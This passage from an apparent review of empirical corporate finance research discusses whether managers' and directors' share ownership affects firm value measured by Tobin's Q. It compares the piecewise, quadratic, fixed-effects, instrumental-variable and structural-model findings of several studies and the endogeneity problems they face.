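Morck and colleagues began with a December 1980 list of the large shareholders in 456 of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's ranking of the biggest American industrial companies. The list showed which shareholders sat on the board, but omitted directors with less than 0.2% of the stock. They had no figure for Q for 85 of these firms, which left 371. In the median firm, the directors together owned about 3.4% of the stock, and in 103 firms they owned no more than 1%. A minority of boards with large holdings pulled the average up to 10.6%.

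The table gives the average Q at each level of board ownership, before any statistical adjustment. Its last row combines six small groups.

| Board's combined stake | Number of firms | Average Q |
|---|---|---|
| No director above 0.2% | 46 | 0.71 |
| Up to 5% | 171 | 0.88 |
| 5–10% | 38 | 1.00 |
| 10–15% | 27 | 0.89 |
| 15–20% | 15 | 0.99 |
| 20–25% | 22 | 0.76 |
| 25–30% | 9 | 0.59 |
| 30–35% | 6 | 0.66 |
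| 35–40% | 11 | 1.06 |
| 40–45% | 6 | 0.78 |
| 45–50% | 6 | 0.54 |
| Over 50% | 14 | 0.69 |

Average Q rises with board ownership at first but fluctuates above 10%, partly because of individual companies. Without Hewlett-Packard (Q of 3.21) and Searle (1.72), the 35–40% group would average about 0.75. Removing Dow Jones (2.58) would lower the average for companies whose boards held a majority of the shares from 0.69 to 0.54.

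Typical Q also varies by industry, regardless of who owns the shares. Morck and colleagues therefore controlled for each firm's industry, using a fairly fine classification, so they mostly compared firms in the same line of business. They also controlled for research and advertising, which create assets that the denominator of Q leaves out, and for debt and size. Size matters because a large board stake might simply reflect a small firm.

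### Three slopes

Morck and colleagues split every board's stake into three parts so that the slope could change at 5% and 25%. A board with 27% of the shares has 5 percentage points in the first range, 20 in the second and 2 in the third. The regression estimates a separate slope for each range, and the three lines join at 5% and 25%.

| Board's stake | Change in Q per percentage point | t-statistic |
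|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | +0.062 | 3.02 |
| 5–25% | −0.016 | −2.51 |
| Above 25% | +0.008 | 1.96 |

A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. By convention, economists treat a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 as evidence that the true slope is not zero. The first two slopes meet this standard, and the third is borderline.

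Adding up the slopes gives the predicted Q at any stake, compared with an otherwise similar firm whose board owns nothing:

- at 5%, it is 5 × 0.062 = 0.31 higher
- at 25%, it is 0.31 − (20 × 0.016) = −0.01, or about the same
- at 50%, it is −0.01 + (25 × 0.008) = 0.19 higher

On these estimates, the fall in Q as board ownership goes from 5% to 25% cancels all of the rise up to 5%. Q then recovers so slowly that it does not return to its 5% level until the board holds about 65% of the shares. Only four of the 371 boards held more than that.

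### Why 5% and 25%

Morck and colleagues chose turning points of 5% and 25% mainly because that pair fitted the data best of those they tried, and they admitted that the theoretical case for it was weak. American securities regulators require anyone who reaches 5% of a company to disclose it, and one earlier author had treated stakes below 5% as negligible. The 25% figure is the middle of Weston's range for the stake at which hostile bids become hopeless.

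The chosen version fits only slightly better than the alternatives. It accounts for 59.5% of the variation in Q, mostly through the controls. Moving the second turning point to 15%, 20% or 30% lowers the figure to 59.3% or 59.4%, while moving the first to 2.5% lowers it to 58.8%. When Morck and colleagues allowed eight separate slopes, Q dropped sharply between 5% and 10% ownership and again between 20% and 25%, with a statistically insignificant rise between 15% and 20%. The data therefore favour a peak somewhere near 5%, but provide much weaker evidence of where the decline ends.

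Trying several pairs of turning points and keeping the best also makes the slopes look somewhat more certain than they are, because the t-statistics are calculated as if the turning points had been fixed in advance. In earlier drafts, Morck and colleagues estimated an average Q for each bracket of ownership, and the results were much weaker. They took the improvement from using joined straight lines as a sign that such lines suited the data. It also means that a reader who doubts the straight lines has less reason to believe in the curve.

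The pattern did hold in several other checks. It changed little when they left out the 46 firms with negligible board stakes, which were mostly very large and might have performed badly because of their size. It also held when they left out the oil companies or controlled for the growth of each firm's workforce. Replacing the 1980 values of Q with those for 1979 or 1981 gave similar slopes, though the last rise was not significant for 1981. The checks using other years were not fully independent, because they had ownership figures only for 1980 and used them for all three years.

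Limits on managers' wealth probably do not explain the fall. If managers can afford a large percentage only of a cheap company, firms with large board stakes will tend to have low market values even if nobody is entrenched. But large stakes should then also be more common in firms with fewer assets, and among firms whose boards held at least 5%, the correlation between the board's stake and the cost of the firm's assets was only −0.02.

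### The thin upper range

The evidence is weakest for the curve's rise above 25%. Boards owned 25% or more of the shares in only 52 of the firms, and a majority in only 14. Morck and colleagues spread their sample over many industries (about 79, judging from the figures they report for their statistical tests), so few of the 52 had close rivals in the sample with similar board stakes.

The slope above 25% also depends much more on the controls than the other two slopes do. In a regression on board ownership alone, Q rises by 0.057 per point up to 5% and falls by 0.014 per point from 5% to 25%, much as before, but the slope above 25% is practically zero. The recovery appears only after adjusting for industry, research, advertising, debt and size. These adjustments are sensible, so the recovery may still be real.

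### Profits instead of market value

For 315 of the firms, Morck and colleagues repeated the analysis using the profit rate, which is cash flow after depreciation divided by the replacement cost of the assets. Less waste should raise profits, but the hope of a takeover premium should not.

The profit rate rose with board ownership up to 5%, where it was 1.6 percentage points higher than in firms with negligible board stakes, a large difference when the average was 5.5%. Between 5% and 25% it fell by about 1.1 points, but with a t-statistic of only −1.2 the fall could easily be due to chance. Above 25% it hardly changed. The first rise therefore seems to involve more than takeover premiums, while the evidence for entrenchment comes almost entirely from market values. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) criticize the 1988 study because its results do not hold up when the profit rate replaces Q.

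In 1985 Demsetz and Lehn looked for a straight-line relation between profits and the stakes of large shareholders in 511 American companies, and found none. Morck and colleagues also found none when they fitted a single straight line to their own profit data. A line through a rise followed by a fall comes out nearly flat, so a study that tests only for a straight line can miss a relation that exists. Demsetz and Lehn had also counted all large shareholders, whether or not they sat on the board. Large outside investors may be attracted to badly run firms that they hope to take over, which would hide any benefit of concentrated ownership.

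### Founding families

About a quarter of the 371 firms had the founder or a member of the founding family as one of the two top officers. If managers can entrench themselves through status as well as votes, these firms should be worth less than others with the same board stake. But a founder may also be unusually talented, particularly while the business is young. Morck and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by splitting the firms into those incorporated before and after 1950.

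Having the family in charge was associated with a Q 0.15 lower among the older firms (t = −1.91) and 0.47 higher among the newer ones (t = 2.02). The proposed explanation is that founders of young firms contribute skill, whereas in old firms they, or more often their descendants, pursue aims other than value and are too entrenched to remove. The regression held board ownership constant, so the result fits the idea that managers can be entrenched without holding many votes.

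The result also fits other explanations. An heir may be a worse manager than the professional who would otherwise have the job, and a founder who built a company into the Fortune 500 in under thirty years was probably exceptional. The estimate for older firms is also not robust. When Morck and colleagues entered the holdings of the top two officers and the rest of the board separately, the family's effect shrank to −0.125 with a standard error of 0.109, so it could not be distinguished from zero. Founders tend to be the officers who own the most stock, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the family from that of officers' holdings in a regression.

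### What the authors doubted

Morck and colleagues were not entirely satisfied with their own explanation of the curve, because they thought the first rise was too big. The rise of 0.31 in Q is more than a third of the sample's average of 0.85. In the group with board stakes up to 5%, the average firm's assets would have cost $2.2 billion to replace, so a rise of 0.31 in Q would be worth about $680 million. It is hard to believe that managers of such a firm would waste that much less because they owned 5% of it rather than nothing. Morck and colleagues suspected that some of the correlation arises because successful firms give their managers more stock through bonuses and options.

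They were also surprised that the decline began at about 5%, where votes alone give managers little protection, and said their confidence in that turning point was "not great".

They found the rise above 25% reassuring because incentives could more plausibly explain its size. But that slope depends on 52 firms and on the choice of controls. The statistical evidence for the steep first rise is much stronger, but incentives explain it less easily.

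### A single arch in a larger sample

McConnell and Servaes studied many more firms, with samples of 1,173 nonfinancial companies in 1976 and 1,093 in 1986, all listed on the New York or American Stock Exchange. They took the holdings of officers and directors from the *Value Line Investment Survey*, a guide for investors. These insiders held an average of 13.9% of their company's shares in 1976 and 11.8% in 1986, with medians of 6% and 5%.

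Instead of joining straight lines, they fitted a quadratic, which is a smooth curve with one turning point:

Q = *a* + *bs* + *cs*²

Here *s* is the insiders' stake as a fraction of the shares. If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, the curve is an arch. Its slope at any stake is *b* + 2*cs*, so it peaks where this equals zero, at *s* = −*b*/(2*c*). For 1986 they estimated *b* = 3.0644 and *c* = −4.0740, which puts the peak at

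3.0644 / (2 × 4.0740) = 0.376

or 37.6% of the shares. The same calculation for 1976, with *b* = 1.2145 and *c* = −1.2304, gives 49.4%.

The next table shows how much higher Q would be on each curve at three levels of insider ownership than at zero. The figures for McConnell and Servaes come from their simplest regressions, which have no control variables.

| | 5% stake | 25% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
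| Morck and colleagues, 1980 | +0.31 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
| McConnell and Servaes, 1976 | +0.06 | +0.23 | +0.30 |
| McConnell and Servaes, 1986 | +0.14 | +0.51 | +0.51 |

The curves differ most at a 25% stake, which is the low point of the 1980 curve but well up the arch in the other two years. The arches also fit poorly with Stulz's takeover model, in which firm value is lowest when managers hold half the votes. The 1976 curve is almost exactly at its highest at that stake.

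A quadratic, however, is symmetric about its peak, so the many firms with small stakes help to determine how steeply the curve falls at large stakes, where there are few firms. Controls can also move the peak a long way. When McConnell and Servaes added research, advertising, debt, size and the holdings of institutional investors such as mutual funds, the peak moved from 37.6% to 41.8% in the 1986 sample and from 49.4% to 69% in the 1976 sample. The squared term, which makes the curve bend, was no longer statistically significant for 1976, so with these controls only the 1986 sample gives clear evidence of a downturn.

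Their results are firmer in one respect than those of 1988. When they replaced Q with an accounting return on assets, they found a statistically significant arch in both years. The arch also remained after they removed the highest and lowest 5% of values for Q and for insider ownership, so a few unusual companies did not produce it.

### The missing fall between 5% and 25%

A quadratic can turn only once, so it could not have shown the rise, fall and second rise of the 1988 study. McConnell and Servaes therefore also fitted three straight lines, using that study's turning points of 5% and 25%. Q rose up to 5%, as before, and kept rising between 5% and 25%, although in most versions the rise in this middle range was not statistically significant. Above 25% the line was essentially flat. The three lines reproduced neither the fall nor the second rise of the 1988 study, and they showed little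 of the decline in McConnell and Servaes's own quadratic.

Firm size was the obvious explanation for the difference, because Morck and colleagues had studied only very large firms. McConnell and Servaes ranked their companies by the replacement cost of their assets and repeated the regression on the top half. Q rose with ownership up to 5% and between 5% and 25%, then fell above 25%. The 1988 study had found the opposite in the last two ranges. The comparison is not exact, since the top half of each sample contained more than 500 firms and included public utilities as well as industrial companies. But if large size had caused the 1988 decline between 5% and 25%, one would expect at least some sign of it among these firms.

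They found no other explanation, but several remain possible. One is that the studies used data from different years. Industry controls are a less likely explanation. Morck and colleagues used them more, but the fall in firm value they found between 5% and 25% ownership also appears without any controls, at a slightly lower confidence level.

Errors in the ownership figures may also explain part of the conflict between the two studies. *Ownership Studies* compared four commercial databases with proxy statements, the documents in which companies report their directors' holdings to shareholders. Value Line ranked third for accuracy, and its errors were large enough to affect the conclusions of regressions. McConnell and Servaes had checked part of their 1986 Value Line data against proxy statements, and the two sources agreed to within 3% in about three-quarters of cases. For firms with insider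 stakes above 45%, they used the proxy figure wherever the sources differed and they could not justify Value Line's, and their results barely changed. That is reassuring about the top of the arch, but it does not test the range between 5% and 25%, where the studies disagree.

### Four slopes for chief executives

Hermalin and Weisbach (1991) studied how board composition and share ownership affect firm performance in 142 companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Board composition affects how closely directors watch top management, and share ownership affects management's own incentives. An earlier draft, from 1987, used 134 companies and data for five years between 1971 and 1983. They counted only the shares held by the current chief executive and any former chief executives still on the board, a narrower measure of ownership than the other studies used.

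"The Effects of Board Composition and Direct Incentives on Firm Performance" (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1991) found that Tobin's Q rose with management's stake up to 1%, fell between 1% and 5%, rose between 5% and 20%, and fell above 20%.

The narrower measure could explain part of the difference from the 1988 curve. A chief executive with 1% may sit on a board whose members together hold 5%, so a peak at 1% on one measure might correspond to a peak at 5% on the other. But it cannot explain all of the difference, because Morck and colleagues also ran a regression on the holdings of the top two officers, usually the chairman and the president, and again found that Q rose up to 5% and fell between 5% and 25%. Hermalin and Weisbach found the reverse over most of that range.

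### Where the three agree

The following table sets the directions side by side, using the version of McConnell and Servaes's regression that has straight lines.

| Insiders' stake | Morck and colleagues | McConnell and Servaes | Hermalin and Weisbach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | Up | Up | Up |
| 1–5% | Up | Up | Down |
| 5–20% | Down | Up, mostly not significant | Up |
| 20–25% | Down | Up, mostly not significant | Down |
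| Above 25% | Up | Flat | Down |

All three agree closely only about the first percentage point, though they also agree, more loosely, that Q does not keep climbing at its initial rate. Better incentives could explain this slowdown without any entrenchment if most of the savings they bring come early.

The entrenchment explanation requires firm value to fall over some range as managers' stakes grow, and the studies support one another much less on this point. Each team found a fall in at least one of its regressions, but in different places: between 5% and 25%, beyond a peak around 40% or 50%, or between 1% and 5% and again above 20%. If votes protect managers, the fall should begin near a stake large enough to make a difference in a takeover or a board election, and a chief executive's 2% is far too small. Morck and colleagues suggest that other kinds of protection come with larger stakes,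 but this could explain almost any of these turning points, so it is hard to refute.

Demsetz and Villalonga object to the zigzags for a related reason. If managers' interests change gradually as their stakes grow, the curve should bend steadily in one direction rather than go down and then up again. This objection is weaker against a version of the theory in which managers are fully protected at about 25% and only their incentive keeps growing, because that version predicts a recovery. A curve with four slopes is more vulnerable to it, since entrenchment would have to outweigh incentives between 1% and 5%, and again above 20%.

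The differences are large enough to reverse the practical advice. If a board raises its stake from 10% to 15%, the 1980 slopes imply that Q will fall by 0.08, while the 1986 arch implies that it will rise by 0.10. Both predictions assume that the change in ownership causes the change in value.

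## Whether ownership changes firm value or reflects it

Demsetz had doubts about causation before Morck and colleagues published their curve. He argued in 1983 that a company's ownership results from decisions by people who want to profit from it. If he was right, a correlation between ownership and value may come from circumstances that shape both.

### Owners who choose what suits them

Demsetz expected each company to end up with the ownership that suits it, because founders decide how much of the company to sell, shareholders agree to issue new stock, and investors keep trading the shares. Scattered shareholders may let managers waste some money, but they also bring advantages, such as far more capital than one family could supply. If the advantages make up for the waste, companies with scattered owners should do about as well as companies with concentrated ones. Demsetz and Villalonga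 add that if scattered ownership lowered value, it would be hard to explain why so many companies have kept it for so long.

Ownership can affect firm value even when a regression finds no relation between the two. Suppose a steel company does best when its managers hold 2% of the shares, and a software company does best at 15%. Each is at its best stake, and both have a Q of 1.3. Suppose also that moving away from the best stake lowers a company's Q by 0.001 times the square of the distance in percentage points. Raising the steel managers' stake to 15% would then cut their company's Q by about 0.17. But a regression on these two companies would find no relation between ownership and Q, because both have the same Q.

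Now suppose the software company's Q is 1.8, because its balance sheet omits its most valuable assets. In the regression, Q would now rise by 0.038 for each percentage point of ownership. The steel company's Q would still fall by 0.17 if it raised its managers' stake to 15%.

In their 1985 study, Demsetz and Lehn also tested whether ownership depends on a company's circumstances. The largest shareholders tended to hold more of companies with unstable performance, where close supervision of managers is more useful. They also held more of media companies, perhaps because people enjoy owning a newspaper. After allowing for such influences, Demsetz and Lehn found no relation between ownership and profits. Demsetz and Villalonga describe background work on 431 mining and manufacturing firms, which found that profits affected ownership but ownership did not affect profits.

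The newspaper example also shows a weakness in the argument, which is that the people who choose a company's ownership may want something other than a high share price. A founder may keep 30% of the votes to stay in charge, for example. Outside shareholders might prefer her to own less, but they cannot make her sell. The theory that markets correct unsuitable ownership is therefore least convincing for entrenched managers.

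### Three hidden causes

If owners choose the manager's stake to suit the firm, the stake will depend on the firm's characteristics, many of which will also affect Q. Himmelberg and colleagues give three examples, each comparing two firms that are identical except for one characteristic that researchers cannot observe.

- **Monitoring.** The owners of one firm have a better way of watching their manager. They don't need to give her as much stock, and the firm is worth more because she wastes less. High value therefore goes with a low stake, and a regression will wrongly suggest that ownership reduces value.
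- **Intangible assets.** One firm depends more on things like know-how, which outsiders find harder to supervise than machinery. Its owners give the manager a larger stake. The firm also has a higher Q, because its books understate its assets. Ownership will wrongly appear to raise value.
- **Market power.** One firm faces weak competition, so its manager can be careless without losing customers to rivals. Its owners give her a larger stake to make up for this, while the lack of competition raises profits. Again, ownership will wrongly appear to raise value.

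Two equations show how large the error can be. Let *u* be the hidden characteristic, and leave out everything that researchers can measure:

stake = *c* × *u* + chance

Q = *a* × stake + *k* × *u* + chance

Here *a* is the true effect of ownership. Himmelberg and colleagues build it from two steps, the effect of the stake on the manager's effort and the effect of her effort on Q. A regression that leaves out *u* attributes part of its influence to the stake, and on average the estimated slope differs from *a* by

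*c* × *k* × Var(*u*) / Var(stake)

where Var, the variance, measures how much something differs from firm to firm. The error disappears only if the hidden characteristic has no influence on the stake or no influence on Q.

Suppose ownership has no effect on Q, so *a* is zero, but each unit of intangible assets leads owners to add 2 percentage points to the manager's stake and also adds 0.1 to Q. If nothing else affects the stake, the estimated slope will be 0.05 per percentage point, close to the 0.062 that Morck and colleagues estimated for stakes up to 5%. In the monitoring example, *c* is negative and *k* is positive, so the estimated slope is too low. Real firms differ in all three ways at once, so the examples alone can't establish whether the published slopes are too high or too low.

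### Comparing each firm with itself

Hidden characteristics do less harm if they stay the same over time. A firm that has always depended on know-how has the same *u* in 1985 as in 1990, so subtracting the firm's average from each year's figures removes it:

Q − firm's average Q = *a* × (stake − firm's average stake) + chance

A regression with firm fixed effects tests whether a given firm is worth more in the years when its managers own more of it, rather than whether firms with larger managerial stakes are worth more than other firms.

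Himmelberg and colleagues applied this method to a sample that shrank from 600 firms in 1982 to 330 by 1992, mainly through mergers and acquisitions. These losses could matter for a study of entrenchment, because a takeover can remove a firm whose managers failed to block it. But a statistical correction for them made no significant difference.

They first tried to explain the managers' stake, measured on a logarithmic scale. Size, research, advertising, risk and several other measured characteristics, together with industry effects, explained 58.4% of the variation. Replacing the industry effects with a separate effect for each firm raised this to 88.4%. Much of the difference in ownership between firms therefore comes from lasting characteristics of individual firms that neither their industry nor the measured variables capture.

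Next, they estimated Q using three straight lines, as in the 1988 study. The table gives the change in Q per percentage point of ownership, with standard errors in brackets. Both columns control for measured characteristics.

| Managers' stake | Without firm effects | With firm effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | +0.029 (0.013) | +0.016 (0.017) |
| 5–25% | −0.006 (0.003) | −0.002 (0.004) |
| Above 25% | −0.004 (0.002) | −0.002 (0.002) |

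Without firm effects, Q rises and then falls as managers' stake grows. It keeps falling above 25%, where Morck and colleagues found a small recovery. With firm effects, the three slopes are not statistically significant, either individually or jointly (*p* = 0.58). If ownership had no effect, chance would produce slopes at least this far from zero 58% of the time.

The quadratic version was less robust. Himmelberg and colleagues found McConnell and Servaes's inverted U when ownership was the only explanatory variable, but it disappeared when they controlled for measured characteristics, even without firm effects.

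They also tested directly whether ownership was correlated with the hidden characteristics. In the three-line version with firm effects and all the controls, they rejected the hypothesis that the two were unrelated (*p* = 0.037). The same test for the quadratic version was inconclusive (*p* = 0.16).

### No effect found, or no effect

Adding firm effects cut the slopes by roughly half or more and left their signs unchanged. For stakes up to 5%, the estimate was 0.016 with a standard error of 0.017, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.018 to +0.050. That interval includes both zero and the 0.029 that Himmelberg and colleagues found without firm effects, and it narrowly excludes the 0.062 of the 1988 study. Their result is therefore evidence against a very steep rise, at least in their sample, but it is consistent with either a moderate rise or none. They said only that they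 could not conclude that changes in ownership affect performance.

Zhou (2001), in a published comment on their article, argued that the method might not detect an effect even if there was one. Managerial ownership differs greatly between firms but usually changes little from year to year within a firm. A manager whose stake goes from 10% to 10.3% has almost the same incentives as before. If she is planning for the long term, there is no reason to expect her to run the company noticeably better that year.

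In Himmelberg and colleagues' study, firm effects and measured characteristics together explain 88.4% of the variation in ownership, which leaves 11.6% for estimating ownership's effect on Q. Because a firm's ownership is so stable over time, hidden causes are more plausible, but their influence is also harder to separate from that of ownership.

Errors in the ownership figures make this worse. If a manager's true stake stays at 10% while the records show 10%, 10.4% and 9.8%, the recorded changes are all errors and will be unrelated to Q. Fixed-effects estimates rely on changes within firms, so these errors can push them towards zero. Himmelberg and colleagues acknowledged this but doubted that it was serious in their data, because changes in ownership within firms were related to changes in other characteristics, which would be unlikely if they were mostly errors. This evidence addresses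 the problem of inaccurate records better than it addresses Zhou's objection, which applies even when the records are accurate.

### Looking for an outside influence on ownership

Another way to deal with hidden causes is to use an instrumental variable, which affects ownership but has no other connection with Q. In the earlier example of doctors and health, the instrument might be distance to the clinic. People who live far away go less often, so if distance has no other connection with health, comparing people who live near and far will show how visits affect health.

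Good instruments for ownership are hard to find. Profit margins, for instance, are related to managers' stakes, but they also affect the firm's value directly. In their 1991 study, Hermalin and Weisbach used figures from earlier years as instruments, which increased the estimated effect of ownership. Himmelberg and colleagues object that if the hidden characteristics change slowly, last year's figures will reflect them as much as this year's do.

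Himmelberg and colleagues chose firm size and the volatility of the share price instead. They argued that once they controlled for research, advertising and investment, these two had no clear reason to affect Q except through ownership. With these instruments and no firm effects, they found a strong arch:

Q = constant + 6.29*m* − 10.8*m*² + controls

where *m* is the managers' stake as a fraction of the shares. They report a turning point of about 0.58, which is the ratio of the two coefficients. A quadratic peaks at half that ratio, so the top of this arch is at a stake of about 29%.

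This is some evidence that ownership affects value, but the estimated effect is suspiciously large. At the peak, Q would be 0.92 higher than in a firm whose managers own nothing, about three times the rise that Morck and colleagues already thought too large for incentives to explain. The instruments are also questionable, because size and volatility were strongly related to Q in Himmelberg and colleagues' ordinary regressions even after controlling for ownership, so they may well affect Q directly. Adding firm effects to the instruments made the estimates too imprecise to be useful. Himmelberg and colleagues called the evidence tentative because their instruments were weak.

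### Value as a cause of ownership

Causation may also run from value to ownership, so that a large stake is a reward for success as well as a cause of it. Kole argued for this in *Managerial Ownership and Firm Performance: Incentives or Rewards?* (1996). Himmelberg and colleagues found similar evidence when they used past ownership and Q to predict later ownership and Q, but they preferred to explain it by hidden characteristics that affect both.

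Evidence about timing is hard to interpret because share prices respond to expectations. If investors learn that a founder is about to buy more stock, and expect the company to benefit, Q will rise before her stake does, even though the expected change in ownership caused the rise.

Cho, in *Ownership Structure, Investment, and the Corporate Value* (1998), separated the directions of cause and effect by using three equations, one each for ownership, investment and Q. Each variable could depend on the other two and on various controls. According to Demsetz and Villalonga's summary, Cho first found a nonmonotonic curve similar to the 1988 one. But in the three-equation system, Q affected ownership and ownership did not affect Q. In a 1997 study of companies involved in acquisitions, Loderer and Martin had also found that insider ownership did not predict Q, while a higher Q predicted lower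 insider ownership.

Morck and colleagues suspected that successful firms give their managers more stock, which would make the first part of their curve too steep. But if managers sell stock when the price is high, as Loderer and Martin's result suggests, an ordinary regression will understate any benefit of ownership. Reverse causation is therefore a reason to distrust the curve, but it doesn't by itself show that the true curve is flatter.

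Demsetz and Villalonga found the same negative effect of Q on ownership. They studied 223 of the 511 companies in the 1985 sample, using averages for 1976 to 1980. They allowed for causation in both directions and, unlike the earlier researchers, measured managers' holdings separately from those of the five largest shareholders. They thought the distinction mattered because directors with large stakes often belong to or represent a family that owns much of the company, and may have more in common with outside investors than with hired managers.

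One study used two-stage least squares, a common way of applying instruments. The first stage predicts managers' ownership from the firm's size, risk and other variables. The second stage relates Q to this predicted ownership instead of the actual figure. In ordinary regressions on all 223 firms, Q rose with managers' stakes (*t* = 2.14) and fell with the stakes of the five largest shareholders (*t* = −1.98). Neither relation was statistically significant in the two-stage regressions.

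For managers, however, the estimate barely changed in the full sample. A rise in managers' ownership from 1% to 10% goes with an increase in Q of 0.071 in the ordinary regression and 0.069 in the two-stage regression. The result lost statistical significance because its standard error more than quadrupled, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.22 to a rise of about 0.36. In the 186 unregulated firms, the estimate shrank to about a fifth of its former size, and in a smaller group of 135 firms it became slightly negative. These results are compatible with ownership having no effect, but also with effects large enough to matter.

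This sample was also poorly suited to testing for entrenchment. Managers held less than 3% of the shares in 138 of the firms and less than 10% in 195, leaving only 28 with larger stakes. Demsetz and Villalonga say that management's holdings in most of the firms were too small to give it unfettered control. When they tried the three ownership ranges from the 1988 study, the slopes had the opposite signs to those in that study, and only the slope above 25% came close to significance. They concluded that the original pattern was probably an accident. Their data came from the same source as those of Morck and colleagues, so their failure to find the pattern is evidence against it, but the sample has too few large stakes for the result in the upper ranges to be strong evidence.

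### A hump without entrenchment

If managers' stakes caused the rise and fall in firm value, many shareholders would be passing up a lot of money. In *Structural Models and Endogeneity in Corporate Finance*, Coles, Lemmon and Meschke (2012) found that firm value rose with the chief executive's stake up to 20% and then fell. By that estimate, raising the stake from 14.3% to 20% would add an average of $662 million to a firm's value. They thought it implausible that rearranging ownership could cost more than this. But the extra 5.7% would be expensive in a large company. In one worth $10 billion, it would be $570 million of stock.

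Their main argument is a mathematical model in which every firm already has the ownership that is best for it. Shareholders choose how large the firm should be and what share of its results the chief executive should receive. She then decides how much effort to put in. The firm's cash flow is

*p* × *I*^*y* × *g*^*z* + risk

where *I* is the firm's assets, *g* is the executive's effort and skill, and *p* reflects the profit margin. The exponents *y* and *z* measure how productive the assets and the executive are. A larger stake makes her work harder, but also exposes her to more risk, for which shareholders must pay her. Larger firms have bigger swings in cash flow, so a given percentage stake is riskier for her in a large firm. Votes, takeovers and entrenchment play no part in the model.

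Coles and colleagues used 8,570 annual observations of American companies from 1993 to 2000. Counting options as well as shares, they measured how much the chief executive's wealth changed for each dollar change in shareholders' wealth. The average was 3.3 cents. For each observation, they calculated the values of *y* and *z* that would have made the firm's actual size and the executive's actual stake the best choices. They used these values to calculate what Q should be. Actual Q entered the calculation only through the profit margin, which they set so that the model's average Q in each industry came as close as possible to the actual average.

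When they regressed the model's Q on ownership, they obtained almost the same arch as in the real data:

| | Coefficient on stake | Coefficient on stake squared | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual Q | 8.59 | −21.42 | 20.0% |
| Model's Q | 8.56 | −20.21 | 21.2% |

The arch arises because firms differ in how productive their assets (*y*) and executives (*z*) are. In a typical case, a 10% increase in *y* leads shareholders to build a firm more than four times as large and to give the executive a smaller stake, because the larger firm exposes her to more risk. Q falls by about 9% because the average dollar invested in the larger firm creates less value. When the executive is more productive, shareholders give her a larger stake, but the firm's size and Q hardly change.

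When the firms are ranked by the executive's stake and divided into ten equal groups, *y* falls and *z* rises from the first group to the ninth, so firms become smaller relative to the executive's importance and Q rises with her stake. In the tenth group, both *y* and *z* are high. These executives have large stakes because they are very productive, but their firms also have productive assets and are larger than those in the ninth group, which lowers Q. Q therefore rises and then falls as ownership increases. Every firm already has the best stake for its circumstances, so a firm with low ownership would gain nothing by copying the ownership of a firm at the peak.

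The model produces an arch only under some assumptions about risk. If risk grows in proportion to a firm's size instead of more slowly, Q keeps rising with ownership, at an increasing rate. Under an intermediate assumption, the peak moves to 25.6% ownership. Coles and colleagues suggest that such differences between samples could explain why researchers have found so many different curves.

Because Coles and colleagues knew that *y* and *z* had produced the whole relation between ownership and Q in their artificial data, they could also test the usual remedies for endogeneity. Controlling for a firm's sales weakened the false arch but left it statistically significant. Firm fixed effects, which Zhou had shown might hide a real effect, had the same result, because *y* and *z* changed over time within firms. An instrument based on *z*, which had almost no relation to Q, also failed to remove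 the arch. It disappeared when they controlled for *y* and *z* themselves flexibly enough, but researchers with real data cannot observe either.

In the real data, firm fixed effects made the arch statistically insignificant, as they had for Himmelberg and colleagues. But Coles and colleagues point out that, with the usual controls, the coefficients were similar to those in the artificial data and only the standard errors were larger.

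Producing the right curve doesn't prove that the model describes real firms. It uses two adjustable numbers for each observation to match firm size and ownership, so it would match them whether or not its assumptions were true. Its predictions of Q are a fairer test, and their correlation with actual Q is only 0.34. The executive also has very little effect in the model. At the median *z* of 0.00001, doubling her effort and skill would raise the firm's expected cash flow by less than a thousandth of 1%. The model's arch therefore comes almost entirely from differences in firm size, and is weak evidence on whether good incentives make a firm more valuable. Entrenchment could still explain part of the real curve, since both theories predict a similar shape.

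Even in this model, ownership affects firm value, because an executive with a larger stake works harder. Comparing firms at a single point in time cannot measure that effect, because every firm's stake is already the one its circumstances call for. Himmelberg and colleagues suggested looking for large changes in ownership caused by new tax laws or regulations, but warned that the new rules might also affect a firm's performance directly.

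## Tests that follow changes in ownership

A researcher who knows when insiders' stakes changed can compare the same firm's value shortly before and after. Like firm fixed effects, this rules out lasting differences between firms as an explanation. A short interval also reduces bias from unobserved characteristics that change over the years, because they rarely change within a week.

Managers usually choose when to trade. Suppose a manager learns that a drug trial has succeeded and buys 1% of her company's shares. A week later the news comes out and the price rises by 10%. The rise follows the purchase, but her larger stake did not cause it. Even before the news comes out, investors who see her buying may guess that she knows something and bid up the price.

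### Price reactions to insider purchases

McConnell, Servaes and Lins (2008), in *Changes in insider ownership and changes in the market value*, studied 4,141 share purchases by officers and directors of 1,700 American companies between 1994 and 1999. They counted only open-market purchases of at least 10,000 shares, and dropped days on which another insider of the same company reported a sale. The median purchase cost $213,750 and was 0.15% of the company's shares. Before the purchase, the company's insiders together held a median of 13.8% of its shares. A quarter of these stakes were below 5.7% and a quarter were above 28.9%.

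The share price beat the market by a total of 0.94% on average (median 0.35%) over the day an insider reported a purchase and the next five trading days. Almost any theory of why insiders buy would predict some rise, so the more useful question is whether the size of the rise depended on how much the insiders already owned.

If Q follows the arch that McConnell and Servaes fitted in 1990, *a* + *bs* + *cs*², and insiders raise their stake from *s* to *s* + *d*, then Q changes by

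*bd* + *cd*² + 2*cds*

Because *c* is negative, the last term makes a given purchase worth less when insiders already own a lot. The coefficient on *ds* should also be exactly twice the coefficient on *d*². With stakes written as fractions, and an allowance for the day of the report, the estimate was

price reaction = 0.58*d* − 1.58*d*² − 1.10*ds*

All three coefficients have the predicted sign, with *p*-values of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.07. Their sizes don't fit the predicted two-to-one ratio, under which the estimate of −1.10 should be about −3.2, but the data are too noisy to reject that ratio (*p* = 0.26). When McConnell and colleagues imposed it, the coefficients became 0.38, −0.49 and −0.98. The table applies both sets of coefficients to a purchase of one percentage point.

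| Insiders' stake before the purchase | Reaction, unrestricted | Reaction, with the ratio imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.56% | +0.38% |
| 14% | +0.41% | +0.24% |
| 40% | +0.12% | −0.02% |
| 60% | −0.10% | −0.21% |

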